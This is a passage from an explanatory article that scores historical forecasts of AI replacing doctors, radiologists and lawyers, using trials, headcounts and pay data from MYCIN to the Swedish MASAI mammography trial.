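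Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979), in *Antimicrobial Selection by a Computer*, tested MYCIN on ten cases of meningitis. Eight outside experts rated its recommendations and those of nine human prescribers without knowing which were which. They rated MYCIN's recommendations acceptable 65% of the time, against 42.5% to 62.5% for the five specialists on the Stanford faculty. MYCIN therefore led the best specialist by only two favourable ratings out of 80, 52 to 50. The experts also disagreed so much that neither MYCIN nor any human prescriber scored above 65%.

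INTERNIST-1, from the University of Pittsburgh, covered most of internal medicine and used stored disease profiles instead of if-then rules. Each finding in a profile had one number for how strongly it suggested the disease and another for how often patients with the disease had it. A third number rated the finding's importance regardless of the disease, so massive bleeding counted for more than back pain. A disease gained points for findings that suggested it, and lost points for expected findings that the patient lacked and for important findings that it could not explain.

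An earlier program did badly with patients who had two diseases at once because it treated all diseases as mutually exclusive. INTERNIST-1 picked out the diseases that were alternative explanations for the same findings, chose between those, and then turned to whatever was left.

Miller, Pople and Myers (1982) tested their diagnostic program, INTERNIST-I, on 19 difficult cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* had published as teaching exercises. Of the 43 confirmed diagnoses in these cases, the program got 25 right, the treating doctors got 28, and the experts who discussed the cases for the journal got 35. The developers concluded that the program was not reliable enough for clinical use.

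### Why the revolution had not come by 1987

Schwartz, Patil and Szolovits (1987), in *Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*, asked why computers were still not helping doctors with difficult diagnoses. Few programs, if any, were acting as consultants to doctors. Their explanation was mostly technical:

- The author of a set of rules had to anticipate how each rule would interact with every other one. As a program grew, new rules interfered with old ones in unexpected ways.
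- Programs that matched patients to disease profiles coped badly when a disease took an unusual form, changed over time or altered the signs of a second disease. They also couldn't explain their conclusions.
- Newer programs that reasoned about causes inside the body did better on both counts, but were too slow when they examined every case in detail.

Meanwhile, rule-based programs had succeeded outside medicine, for example at finding faults in telephone lines. Those problems were narrower, and a missed fault does less harm than a missed diagnosis in a seriously ill patient.

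MYCIN matched specialists at choosing drugs for meningitis, so a forecast that programs would be able to do that one task would have come true by 1979. But a hospital doctor also has to notice that the patient might have meningitis, and MYCIN was designed on the assumption that someone already had. The technical explanation is still incomplete, because Barnett's experience in the 1960s and Ackerman's account of 2000 both suggest that hospitals and professional rules would have slowed the adoption of better programs too.

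The article concluded that it still seemed "possible" that programs would greatly assist doctors by 2000, but "highly unlikely" that they would do so much sooner. The first forecast is too weak to be judged right or wrong, but the second was right. Schwartz had moved from "probably" to "possible" after 17 years of evidence.

### Khosla's 80%

The investor Vinod Khosla, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, is famous for predicting in 2012 that machines would replace 80% of doctors. He made several quite different forecasts that year.

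In an article written in January and reprinted in Khosla Ventures' *Do we Need Doctors or Algorithms?*, Khosla thought it very likely that in 10 to 15 years his phone could give him an opinion "far more accurate" than the average physician's. This assumed that investment continued and that the American Medical Association did not block it politically. He also wrote that "eventually, we won't need the average doctor", but that the top 10 or 20% would be needed for at least two more decades.

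The best-known version comes from a talk Vinod Khosla gave in San Francisco on 28 August 2012. Liu (2012), a family doctor who attended, gives the claim in *Vinod Khosla* as "Eighty percent of doctors could be replaced by machines", with no deadline. By December the claim had changed from 80% of doctors to 80% of their work. Khosla's *Technology Will Replace 80-Percent of What Doctors Do* appeared under a summary saying that data-driven health care would not replace physicians entirely. In 2016 the investor Marc Andreessen said Khosla believed doctors were "going to go away", and Khosla objected angrily, according to Fortune's *How Virtual Doctor Visits Could Rehumanize Health Care* (2016).

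Boys Who Cried AI lists a failed Khosla prediction that technology would replace 80% of what doctors do "within the next decade", and cites the January article. The article contains neither that sentence nor that deadline.

Liu wondered where the 80% came from. It may come from Khosla's remark in the January article that 80% of doctors are below the top 20%. A machine as good as a doctor at the 80th percentile would by definition be better than 80% of doctors, but that does not show how many of them a hospital could do without. Replacing 80% of doctors' work is a separate claim. If machines did 80% of the work in each case, doctors' total hours would stay the same only if patients sought five times as much care.

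Khosla's capability claim has held up well. *A Novel Bayesian General Medical Diagnostic Assistant Achieves Superior Accuracy* (2022) is weak early evidence for it. One program was 93% accurate, compared with 75% for doctors, but the doctors' figure came from earlier research. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh and colleagues (2024) ran a randomised trial in which 50 doctors worked through written cases. The language model GPT-4, working alone, scored 16 percentage points higher than doctors using conventional resources. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, Nori and colleagues (2025) tested a Microsoft system on the kind of journal case that had been too hard for INTERNIST-1. The system solved up to 85.5% of the cases, while experienced doctors, who were not allowed to consult books or colleagues, averaged 20%.

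Access to GPT-4 hardly improved doctors' diagnoses in the Goh trial, even though the model could do the task itself. Doctors who could use it scored 76%, compared with 74% for those who could not.

The table scores the main forecasts with the word-to-probability conversions from the previous section. For 1962 it uses the lower value of 70%.

| Forecast | Kind of claim | Outcome | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
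| Zworykin, 1962: central diagnostic computer in routine use by 2012 | Assistance | Did not happen | 0.49 |
| Lusted, 1962: most of the regular health check at home by 2000 | Assistance | Did not happen | 0.49 |
| Schwartz, 1970: powerful extension of the doctor's intellect by 2000 | Assistance | Disputed, probably did not happen | 0.49, or 0.09 if it happened |
| Maxmen, 1976: no private practice by 2010 | Disappearance | Did not happen | 0.81 (0.49–0.98) |
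| Maxmen, 1976: no physicians by about 2025 | Disappearance | Did not happen | 0.81 (0.49–0.98) |
| Schwartz, Patil and Szolovits, 1987: great assistance much before 2000 "highly unlikely" | Assistance | Did not happen, as forecast | 0.09 or lower |
| Khosla, January 2012: more accurate than the average doctor by 2027 | Capability | Happened on written cases | 0.01 (0.00–0.09) |
| Khosla, August 2012: 80% of doctors "could" be replaced | Employment | No deadline | Not scored |

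### Sedasys

A regulator accepted that Sedasys, a machine made by Johnson & Johnson, could do part of a specialist's job, but hospitals didn't want it. The machine gave the sedative propofol to patients having a colonoscopy or a similar examination of the stomach. It monitored their breathing, blood oxygen and heart, checked that they still responded to prompts, and reduced or stopped the drug at signs of trouble.

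The US Food and Drug Administration rejected the Sedasys sedation machine in 2010 and approved it in 2013, but only for healthy adults and only where an anaesthesia professional was immediately available. In 2015 a Washington Post headline said the machine "could one day replace anesthesiologists". The newspaper put the machine's cost at $150 to $200 per procedure, against about $2,000 for an anaesthesiologist. Johnson & Johnson stopped selling it in 2016 because sales were poor.

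The headline can't be scored as right or wrong because it used the word "could". But anyone who took the 2013 approval as the start of deployment would have been wrong. Anaesthesiologists had opposed the machine, and the rule requiring one to be nearby probably reduced the savings that made it attractive.

### Doctors who expected never to be replaced

Doctors have made the opposite kind of forecast about themselves. In *Computerization and the future of primary care* (2018), Blease, Bernstein and colleagues asked 720 British general practitioners (GPs) whether technology would ever be able to "fully replace and not merely aid" doctors in six tasks, performing at least as well as the average GP. Those who thought so then estimated when. The last column below shows their answers recalculated as a share of all 720.

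| Task | Unlikely ever | Expected within ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 68% | 11% |
| Predicting the course of an illness | 47% | 26% |
| Referral to other professionals | 62% | 22% |
| Personal treatment plans | 61% | 22% |
| Empathic care | 94% | 2% |
| Documentation | 20% | 64% |

About half of the GPs invited took part. The survey offered no "don't know" option, so some answers may be guesses. Final-year medical students in Ireland have given similar answers. In *Computerization of the Work of General Practitioners*, 63% of those surveyed thought technology would probably never fully replace GPs in diagnosis.

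*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Primary Care* (Blease, Kaptchuk and colleagues, 2019) analysed the comments that 66 of the British GPs added. One wrote of a "6th sense". Another doubted that a machine could draw the necessary information out of a patient, and a third pointed out that the same person may rate a symptom 1 out of 10 today and 10 tomorrow. A few disagreed, including one who thought technology and staff without medical degrees could replace GPs "easily".

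A forecast that something will never happen can only be proved wrong, and that could happen at any time. If a machine ever matches GPs at diagnosis, the 44% who answered "unlikely" will each score 0.49, and the 24% who answered "extremely unlikely" will each score about 0.90, assuming that answer means a 5% chance.

The objection about drawing information out of patients was a good one in 2018, because most tests gave the program a written case that already contained the relevant facts. *Towards Conversational Diagnostic Artificial Intelligence* (Tu et al., 2025) tested it directly. Actors playing patients in 159 scenarios consulted either Google's system AMIE or one of 20 primary care doctors by text message, without knowing which. AMIE's diagnoses were more accurate. Specialists rated it higher on 30 of 32 measures, and the actors rated it higher on 25 of 26, including how well it listened.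 Text messages put the doctors at a disadvantage, since they normally see and examine their patients. Even so, seven years after most GPs had said "never", AMIE had questioned and diagnosed patients better than doctors in a controlled test. The GPs' forecasts about diagnosis now look too late, and those about empathy look less safe than 94% agreement would suggest.

### The position in 2026

The number of doctors has not fallen as the disappearance claims predicted. The Federation of State Medical Boards counted about 878,000 licensed physicians in the United States in 2012 and about 1,019,000 in 2020, a rise of 16%, or roughly 10% per head of population. Some of them no longer see patients, so the figures are only a rough guide to employment. In Britain, 97% of the GPs whom Blease and colleagues surveyed thought the country had too few GPs.

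Most diagnostic software in hospitals still advises a clinician. *Artificial Intelligence in Digital Self-Diagnosis Tools*, an overview of earlier reviews, notes that many such systems still follow branching logic written by hand from clinical guidelines, though a growing number learn from patient data. The main exceptions to this advisory role are narrow tools such as IDx-DR, which American clinics have been able to use since 2018 to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina without a specialist reading them.

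Prescribing has been automated more slowly than diagnosis. In January 2026 Utah and the company Doctronic announced a pilot in which software renews prescriptions for people with chronic conditions without a doctor approving each one. It covers about 190 common drugs and excludes addictive painkillers, drugs for attention deficit disorder and injections. Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug before the software works alone. The software can only continue treatments that a human prescriber started.

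## Radiologists: the 2016 forecast after ten years

Hinton's forecast about radiologists is easier to check than most forecasts about doctors because he gave a time frame in years, and trials, headcounts and salary surveys now cover much of that period.

### The forecasts of 2016

Hinton said in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He called it "completely obvious" that deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years, because the software would get a lot more experience. He then hedged, in a remark The New Republic quotes in full: "It might be 10 years, but we've got plenty of radiologists already."

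Hinton's remark about having plenty of radiologists connects his prediction with his advice. Radiology residencies, the hospital training after medical school, often last five or six years, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) notes in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*. A doctor who started in 2016 would have finished just as Hinton expected software to outperform radiologists, and if the software came late, the radiologists already in practice could handle the work until it arrived. But Hinton gave no argument that hospitals would need fewer radiologists if the software were better.

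A 2016 article in a leading radiology journal, quoted by the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, went further. It said that machine learning would become "a powerful force in radiology in the next 5 to 10 years" and that "in a few years there may be no specialty called radiology". The first statement is too vague to score, and the second is hedged with "may".

Two radiologists debated this about a month after Hinton's talk, at the annual meeting of the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA). RSNA's *Not So Elementary* (2016) describes the debate. Both expected the job to change but survive. Bradley Erickson of the Mayo Clinic thought deep learning would likely be able to write reports on mammograms and chest X-rays in five years, and on most diagnostic imaging in 15 to 20. Eliot Siegel of the University of Maryland called it "silly" to expect replacement within 20 years. He predicted that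 there would be more radiologists by then, and that computers would draft only preliminary reports.

*Prediction Machines*, a 2018 book by Gans and two other economists, listed five tasks that would stay with people in the short and medium term: choosing which image to take, using images during procedures, interpreting what the software produces, training it on new equipment, and overruling it. The book left open whether radiologists or other specialists would do them.

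### Test sets and other hospitals

Hinton's prediction has held up well on benchmarks, which are standard collections of scans with known answers. Several companies sell models that detect hundreds of diseases and beat radiologists on these benchmarks. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cleared more than 700 radiology models, according to Mousa. About 60% of these models deal with stroke, breast cancer or lung cancer, which together account for a minority of the scans that American radiologists read.

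Benchmarks also tend to leave out the hard cases. Developers usually train on scans where two or three experts agreed on the diagnosis, and they discard images that are dark, blurred or taken at an odd angle. Among 2024 models whose makers reported the number of test sites, 38% were tested on data from a single hospital. Accuracy falls at other hospitals, which may use different scanners and record data differently. One radiologist told Mousa about a model that labels surgical staples as bleeding because both look bright.

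When a model beats a panel of radiologists on a test set, the panel's score may also be a poor guide to how its members perform at work. One study of 27 mammogram readers found almost no correlation between how well they did on a test set and how well they did with real patients.

### Computer-aided mammography, 1998 to 2018

Experience with earlier software had already shown that results in clinics can differ greatly from results in trials. In 1998 the FDA approved programs that mark suspicious spots on mammograms. Trials had found that radiologists were more accurate with such programs. Medicare, the US government's insurance for older people, began paying for the software in 2001, and radiologists received $7 more for each screening mammogram if they used it. By 2010 they were using it on about 74% of American mammograms.

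Researchers then analysed 430,000 mammograms taken in ordinary practice at 43 clinics in Colorado, New Hampshire and Washington between 1998 and 2002. At the seven clinics that adopted the software, doctors did 20% more biopsies and found no more cancers than before. Other large studies had similar results. With a second human reader, by contrast, clinics caught more cancers and called back slightly fewer women. Medicare stopped the extra payment in 2018.

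An experiment from 2004 suggests one reason for the failure. Twenty specialists read a set of mammograms with software marking possible cancers, and a different group read the same films without it. The readers with the software found barely half of the cancers, while those without it found 68%. The difference was largest for cancers the software had missed, so many readers seem to have taken the absence of a mark as a sign that there was no cancer.

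The software was a success in 2010 if measured by how many radiologists used it, but the extra payment probably did more to spread it than any benefit to patients did.

### The Swedish trial

Newer software has passed a much harder test, the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial, which enrolled 105,934 women at four sites in south-west Sweden between April 2021 and December 2022. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) report in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* that a computer randomly assigned each woman to one of two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram, which is normal practice in Europe.

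In the other group, software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10, with about a tenth at each score. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas on mammograms that scored 8 or more. These marks were hidden at first, and the radiologists were told to switch them on only at the end of their own reading. This may have protected them from the false reassurance of the older programs, although they could see the risk score throughout.

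In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) followed the women for two years and counted interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed between screenings. The table combines results from the two papers with the interval cancer counts in Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

| | Software and one or two radiologists | Two radiologists |
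|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of all cancers caught at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Radiologists in the software group did 44% fewer readings, found 29% more cancers and raised almost the same number of false alarms. The benefit to patients is less certain. The software group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers (those diagnosed between screenings), a difference that could be due to chance. Without the software, radiologists might have found many of the other extra cancers at the next screening, and some might never have caused harm. Two years of follow-up is too short to tell.

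Non-randomised studies of screening programmes elsewhere found similar results. The review *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that detection in Denmark rose from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 screenings with AI, while the reading workload fell by a third. In a German study of 463,094 women, the detection rate was 6.7 per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without.

MASAI tested whether software can replace the second reader of a mammogram, and for about 90% of women it could. A radiologist still read every mammogram. The same procedure would save almost no reading work where only one radiologist reads each mammogram, as is usual in the United States. Many Swedish regions, which already used two readers, have started to use AI in screening, according to Lund University.

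### Permission, insurance and use

In June 2026 Hinton told Big Technology (*He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists*, 2026) he had predicted that in about five years "radiologists wouldn't be reading scans anymore". This is a claim about how AI would be used in practice, and it is stronger than what he said in 2016. It was wrong after both five and ten years.

The FDA makes it much harder to sell software that works alone than software that advises a doctor. The maker of an advisory program only has to show that it performs as well as a product already on the market. The maker of an autonomous program also has to show that it will reject any scan that is blurred, comes from an unusual scanner or is outside the range it can handle. IDx-DR, which checks photographs of the retina, is only for adults with no earlier diagnosis of diabetic eye disease, and has to stop and refer the patient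 if the photograph is poor. A company that retrains an approved model needs a new approval, so the products in hospitals lag behind the best models.

Insurance is a separate obstacle. Diagnostic errors account for roughly a third of American malpractice payouts, and insurers worry that one faulty program could harm many patients before anyone noticed. Many policies now cover only readings that a licensed physician has reviewed, and the insurer Berkley has a clause called the "Absolute AI Exclusion". The company behind IDx-DR deals with this by promising to pay for damage from the program's errors, provided the clinic followed the FDA's conditions. Medicare and Medicaid, which covers people on low incomes, pay for reading a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez.

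By one 2024 estimate, 48% of radiologists used any AI. In a 2025 survey, only 19% of respondents who had begun to try or deploy it reported high success. Nearly all of this use is advisory, so the share of American scans that no radiologist reads must be far smaller. In Europe, Vara received clearance for normal mammograms a month before the ten years in Hinton's forecast ended.

### Jobs, training places and pay

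The number of American radiologists has risen since 2000, on every count that covers more than one year.

| Count | Earlier | Later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| American Medical Association, radiologists mainly in patient care | 28,444 (2000) | 37,068 (2019) | +30% |
| Yale study, practising radiologists | 34,328 (2010) | 38,306 (2022) | +12% |
| Radiologists enrolled with Medicare | 30,723 (2014) | 36,024 (2023) | +17% |

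The first row comes from the Bureau of Labor Statistics article, the second from AuntMinnie's *Radiologist pipeline trails increase in training positions*, and the third from Imaging Technology News (2024). The levels are less reliable than the trends. *Projected US Radiologist Supply, 2025 to 2055* also uses Medicare records and gives a figure of 37,482 radiologists for 2023. The Bureau of Labor Statistics estimates only 31,960 from its survey of employers, which leaves out the self-employed. The economist Christoph Herpfer told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the number of active radiologists had grown by about 10% in the decade since Hinton spoke.

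The number of radiologists per 100,000 people barely grew, from 11.1 in 2010 to 11.5 in 2022. Radiologists' share of all American physicians fell from 4.55% in 2010 to 4.26% in 2019, but it had already been falling for six years when Hinton made his forecast, so the decline is not good evidence of automation.

Training places have increased too. Published totals differ because some include interventional radiology, in which doctors use images to guide procedures such as unblocking an artery. The totals below are for diagnostic radiology alone and are added up from figures in AuntMinnie (2026).

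| Year | Places offered | Places filled |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1,129 | 1,128 |
| 2023 | 1,149 | 1,149 |
| 2024 | 1,162 | 1,158 |
| 2025 | 1,208 | 1,189 |
| 2026 | 1,239 | 1,214 |

Including interventional radiology, the 2026 total was 1,478, up 5% from the year before, though Radiology Business' *Match Day 2026* (2026) reports that the number of applicants fell.

The forecast may have deterred some people from radiology, but this can't have contributed much to a shortage from about 2022 on. The radiologist in training who wrote for The New Republic knows "at least a few people" who chose other careers because of such predictions, and Siegel said in 2016 that two residents had emailed him to ask whether they should quit. But students who were in college in 2016 began reaching residency in about 2022, and from then on programmes filled at least 98% of their places each year. Other applicants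 took the places of those who stayed away, so deterrence may have changed who became a radiologist.

Radiologists' pay has risen, as one would expect in a shortage. Mousa gives an average of $520,000 in 2025, 48% more than in 2015. Consumer prices rose by about a third over that decade, so the real increase was closer to 10%. Quiroz-Gutierrez cites a later survey that found $571,000, up 9% in a year. In May 2026 a recruiting site counted 7,469 open radiology jobs, of which 1,470 had been open for more than 60 days. The total is about one open job for every five radiologists, although some jobs were probably counted more than once.

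Part of the shortage comes from radiologists leaving the workforce. The American College of Radiology (ACR) reports that 2.5% left in 2022, compared with 1.1% in 2014. If training programmes had followed Hinton's advice and taken no one after 2016, new radiologists would have stopped arriving in about 2021. At the 2022 rate of leaving, the profession would then have shrunk by roughly 12% in five years. Radiologists' caseloads grew by 25% between 2018 and early 2025.

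One group of radiologists, those who work mainly with children, shrank from 2,190 in 2016 to 2,032 in 2023. AI is an unlikely cause, since few of the scans that developers train it on are of children.

### Scoring the forecasts

The table applies the earlier conversions from words to probabilities, with 95% for "completely obvious". Hinton's own deadline is the end of 2021.

| Forecast | Kind of claim | Outcome | Brier score |
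|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton: better than radiologists at some single tasks on a test set | Capability | Happened | 0.00 (0.00–0.02) |
| Hinton: better at everything radiologists read | Capability | Did not happen | 0.90 (0.72–0.98) |
| Hinton, as he put it in 2026: radiologists no longer read scans | Deployment | Did not happen | 0.90 (0.72–0.98) |
| Hinton's advice, read as a forecast: no need for new radiologists | Disappearance | Did not happen | 0.90 (0.72–0.98) |
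| 2016 journal article: there "may" be no specialty | Disappearance | Did not happen | Not scored |
| Erickson: software "likely" able to report mammograms and chest X-rays by 2021 | Capability | Disputed | 0.09 if it happened, 0.49 if not |
| Siegel: more radiologists in 2036 than in 2016 | Employment | Open, on course | None yet |
| *Prediction Machines*: five tasks stay with people for now | Deployment, denied | Correct so far | 0.01 (0.00–0.09) |

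Moving Hinton's deadline to 2026 would change only the second row, from a clear failure to a disputed case. The best models now cover many findings at once, but nobody has shown that one system reads the full range of scans better than radiologists in ordinary hospitals.

Whether Erickson's forecast held up depends on what counts as a report. Software can draft reports, but the first European clearance for mammogram reports that need no radiologist came almost five years after the date he predicted.

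### Why radiologists are still busy

One common explanation is that reading scans is only part of the job. A 2012 study followed radiologists at three hospitals and found that they spent 36% of their time interpreting images and the rest on other work, such as supervising scans, talking to other doctors and teaching. A reader of Mousa's article objected that many radiologists now work entirely from home and do little except read. Hinton told Big Technology that his model for the profession was a former student who didn't particularly like people and had taken a job just interpreting scans.

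Suppose software did all the reading, and all other work grew in proportion to the number of scans. The radiologists in the 2012 study spent 64% of their time on other work, so their total hours would stay the same if the number of scans rose by 56% (1.56 × 0.64 ≈ 1). For someone who spends 90% of the day reading, the number of scans would have to rise tenfold.

The second explanation is rising demand, which has a good precedent in hospitals' switch from film to digital images in the early 2000s. Vancouver General found that within a year, its radiologists became 27% more productive with plain X-rays and 98% more productive with CT scans. No radiologists lost their jobs. Emergency patients' X-ray reports took half as long, and doctors ordered more scans. Whole-body CT, once reserved for exceptional injuries, became common. In the United States, imaging per 1,000 insured patients rose by 60%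 between 2000 and 2008. According to *Computer-Aided Detection for Breast Cancer Screening in Clinical Settings*, the workload at one institution grew so much by 2010 that an average radiologist would have had to interpret an image every three or four seconds.

The growth in demand since 2016 is harder to credit to AI. About half of radiologists did not use it in 2024, and those who did often used it on a small share of their scans. An ageing population and wider insurance cover probably explain more of the increase.

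The third explanation is that payers, insurers and regulators require a doctor's signature. It fits the period best because it explains why software rarely read scans alone, even for tasks it does well. The past decade therefore has not tested the other two explanations under autonomous reading. We don't know whether radiologists would then stay busy with their other tasks, or whether patients would want enough extra scans.

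Better models could remove some of these obstacles. They could cover more diseases and stay accurate at unfamiliar hospitals, and with enough evidence they could pass the FDA's test for working alone. A long safety record might persuade insurers to offer cover, though one error could still affect many patients. Only the government can change Medicare's payment rule, but the rule would be harder to defend if software were plainly more accurate than the doctors who sign the reports. Better image reading would not automate the rest of a radiologist's job, but other software is starting to do some of it. Rad AI, a company whose software writes the conclusions of reports, says it saves radiologists close to an hour per shift.

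### Hinton's revisions and the hospital executive

By 2025, Hinton had come to expect that AI and radiologists together would do most image reading, AuntMinnie reports. He said AI was making radiologists "a whole lot more efficient in addition to improving accuracy", according to a New York Times article quoted in The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton's wildly overconfident AI prediction failed*.

A year later he was more critical, telling Big Technology that it had been a bad prediction and that he was "way early". He explained that cheaper readings lead to more scans and that he had not known enough about what radiologists do. He still expects AI to read nearly all scans eventually, while radiologists consult on a few tricky cases and do other work. He said he didn't know whether there would be more or fewer radiologists. The new forecast is more careful about jobs, but nobody will be able to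 score it because it has no date.

Mitchell Katz, who runs NYC Health + Hospitals, the largest public hospital system in the United States, said on 25 March 2026 that "we could replace a great deal of radiologists with AI at this moment" if the system was ready to take on the regulatory challenge. *Hospital CEO Says He Would Replace Radiologists with AI Right Now* reports that he expected "major savings" from letting AI do the first reading of mammograms and X-rays. Radiologists called his remarks "dangerous" and "naive". According to AuntMinnie's *ARRS*, Jack Brunner, who directs radiology for Los Angeles County's health department and once reported to Katz's deputy there, called the suggestion unrealistic and unhelpful at a conference in April.

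Both sides have money at stake. Katz's hospitals pay radiologists, and the radiologists are defending their own work. Radiology Business' *CEO of America's largest public hospital system* notes that radiologists have become more expensive. The critics' best evidence is a Stanford finding that AI imaging tools can generate diagnoses for X-rays they never analysed. Katz can cite good results in breast screening, but a radiologist read every mammogram in the Swedish trial, whereas Katz wants to save money on radiologists. His statement is conditional and uses the word "could", so it gets no score. It would become a forecast if he named a year and the number of radiologists his hospitals would employ once the rules had changed.

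## Lawyers, accountants and journalists

Richard Susskind, a British adviser on legal technology and the best-known forecaster of lawyers' future, has mostly predicted that lawyers' work would change, whereas Hinton predicted that machines would take over radiologists' main task. Forecasts that work would change have held up better, though many are too vague to score.

### Susskind's forecasts since 1996

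In 1988 Susskind and the Oxford lawyer Phillip Capper released software that calculated the last date on which someone could sue over damage that had stayed hidden. The user answered a series of questions, and the program followed one of more than two million paths through the rules, which cut hours of research to minutes. Susskind (2010) recalls in *Legal informatics* that Capper, who had written the first book on the relevant statute, admitted that the program often did better than he did. Susskind thought such programs would help with problems that experts find easy and other people find hopeless, but he did not expect them to match the best judges in hard cases.

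Susskind's *The Future of Law* (1996) predicted that within 20 years, email would become the main way for lawyers and clients to communicate, and lawyers would turn to the web first for legal research. Both predictions had come true by 2016. Susskind remembers the Law Society of England and Wales responding that he should not be allowed to speak in public, so the email forecast can't have seemed safe at the time.

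Nelson and Simek reread Susskind's book in *Back to the Future* (2013) and found that he was right about video hearings, cheap standardised legal services and court computer systems that can't exchange data. He was wrong that televisions and computers would merge in Britain within three to five years. Susskind himself said in Law Technology Now's *Richard Susskind* (2020) that he had the direction right but was "probably five years out". Neither assessment is a proper score, because Susskind was marking his own work and Nelson and Simek picked out examples without counting every prediction.

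A later forecast was also a few years early. In *The End of Lawyers?* (2008), Susskind expected that within about ten years, software that analyses information would catch up with software that stores and sends it. Language models that could analyse information for ordinary users arrived in late 2022.

Susskind's *The End of Lawyers?* predicts that the jobs of many traditional lawyers will be "substantially eroded and often eliminated", but also that new legal jobs will appear, and it gives no date for either. This is a milder forecast than the title suggests, and milder than Maxmen's prediction of the end of physicians. Susskind told the Law Society of Scotland (2013) that he chose the title to provoke a debate.

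Susskind has put dates on several broader forecasts:

- In 2009 he predicted "fundamental change in the legal services market" over the next decade, according to ABA Journal (2009).
- In *Tomorrow's Lawyers* (2013), which *Living Through a Paradigm Shift* quotes, he wrote that lawyers and legal institutions were "poised to change more radically over the next two decades" than in the previous two hundred years.
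- In *The Future of the Professions* (2015), he and his son Daniel predicted a gradual dismantling of the traditional professions, perhaps in two to three decades, as practicePRO (2016) summarises it.
- In the 2020 interview he said that in the 2020s technology would "replace rather than augment a lot of our old traditional legal practices".

Nobody can score the first two forecasts, because Susskind did not define fundamental or radical change. The last forecast is close to a claim about deployment and stays open until the end of 2029. Checking it will require figures on how much legal work leaves a firm without a lawyer's review.

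### Software that reads documents

In March 2011 The New York Times published an article by John Markoff headlined "Armies of Expensive Lawyers, Replaced by Cheaper Software". It was about discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side hands over relevant documents. In a large case, finding them may mean sorting through millions of documents. With a method called predictive coding, lawyers label a sample as relevant or not, and software learns from the sample how to sort the rest.

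*Lawyers Face Displacement By Computers At Fraction Of Cost* (Recht, 2011) quotes Markoff's comparison of two cases. In 1978 television studios spent more than $2.2 million examining six million documents. In January 2011 a firm helped analyse 1.5 million documents for less than $100,000. Recht converts the first sum to $7.4 million in 2011 dollars, which means the cost per document fell by about 95%, from about $1.23 to less than 7 cents. The $100,000 figure may leave out some of the lawyers' own time.

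The article contained two forecasts. Mike Lynch, whose company Autonomy sold such software, said that the legal sector "will likely employ fewer, not more, people in the U.S." He estimated that one lawyer could now do document review that had once taken 500. The computer scientist Tom Mitchell predicted that within ten years "computers can understand quite a bit about language". Language Log's *Legal automation* (2011) called Mitchell's prediction probably true of systems in wide use, but attributed young lawyers' trouble finding work to the recession and over-recruitment by law schools.

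The software was good at document review. The economist James Bessen cites a study in which it found 95% of the relevant documents, compared with 51% for people. The effect on employment depends on how much of their time lawyers spent on this work.

In *Can Robots Be Lawyers?* (2017), Remus and Levy measured how lawyers divided their billed hours among tasks, using invoices that law firms sent to corporate clients between 2012 and early 2015. The 2014 invoices alone totaled $2.31 billion. Lawyers label each piece of work with one of 114 standard codes, which Remus and Levy grouped into 13 tasks. Document review took 4.1% of billed hours at firms with more than 1,000 lawyers and 3.6% at smaller firms. Even among first- and second-year lawyers at the largest firms, it took only 8.5%.

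In 2012, document review made up only 6% of hours at the largest firms. Remus and Levy think this is more likely because clients had already moved the work to cheaper people than because software had taken it over. By 2004 firms could hire large numbers of temporary contract lawyers to sort documents, while predictive coding was not in wide use until a federal judge approved it in 2012.

The biggest gap in the data is that the invoices don't cover those contract lawyers. If software could replace a large group of lawyers, many of them were contract lawyers. People in the industry told Remus and Levy that software had replaced contract lawyers on some of the work, but that the number of documents had grown enough to keep employment steady. Their accounts are weaker evidence than the invoices. The data also leave out lawyers who practise alone, about 40% of the profession.

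Remus and Levy then estimated how many hours all the new legal software could save. They assumed it would cut document review by 85%, partly structured tasks such as legal research and drafting by 19%, and everything else, including advising clients and appearing in court, by 5%. If every firm adopted everything at once and the amount of legal work stayed the same, lawyers' hours would fall by about 13%. Document review would account for only about 3.5 percentage points of that. Spread over five years, the fall would be about 2.5% a year, faster than productivity was growing in the American economy as a whole.

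They expected firms to adopt the software slowly. A firm that bills by the hour has little reason to save hours, and in a partnership the partners pay for new technology out of their own profits. Levy later complained in *MIT professor allays bar's fears* (Murphy, 2017) that long-run forecasts about work often cover only the technology and leave out how courts and other institutions will react.

The number of American lawyers has grown since Markoff's article. There were 1,180,386 active lawyers in 2009 (ABA Journal, *Lawyer count in US increases 14.5% from decade ago*, 2019) and 1.37 million in 2025 (ABA Journal, *Number of US lawyers increases for first time since 2020*, 2025). The number rose by 16%, while the population grew by about 11%. Nearly all of the growth came before 2020, when there were 1,363,017 lawyers, according to the legal website 2Civility. The number stopped growing much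 before language models were good enough to be a likely cause.

These figures include everyone with an active licence, but only about 800,000 people work as lawyers, according to Above the Law (2026). Lynch's forecast also covered the whole legal sector, including paralegals and secretaries, so a count of lawyers does not fully test it.

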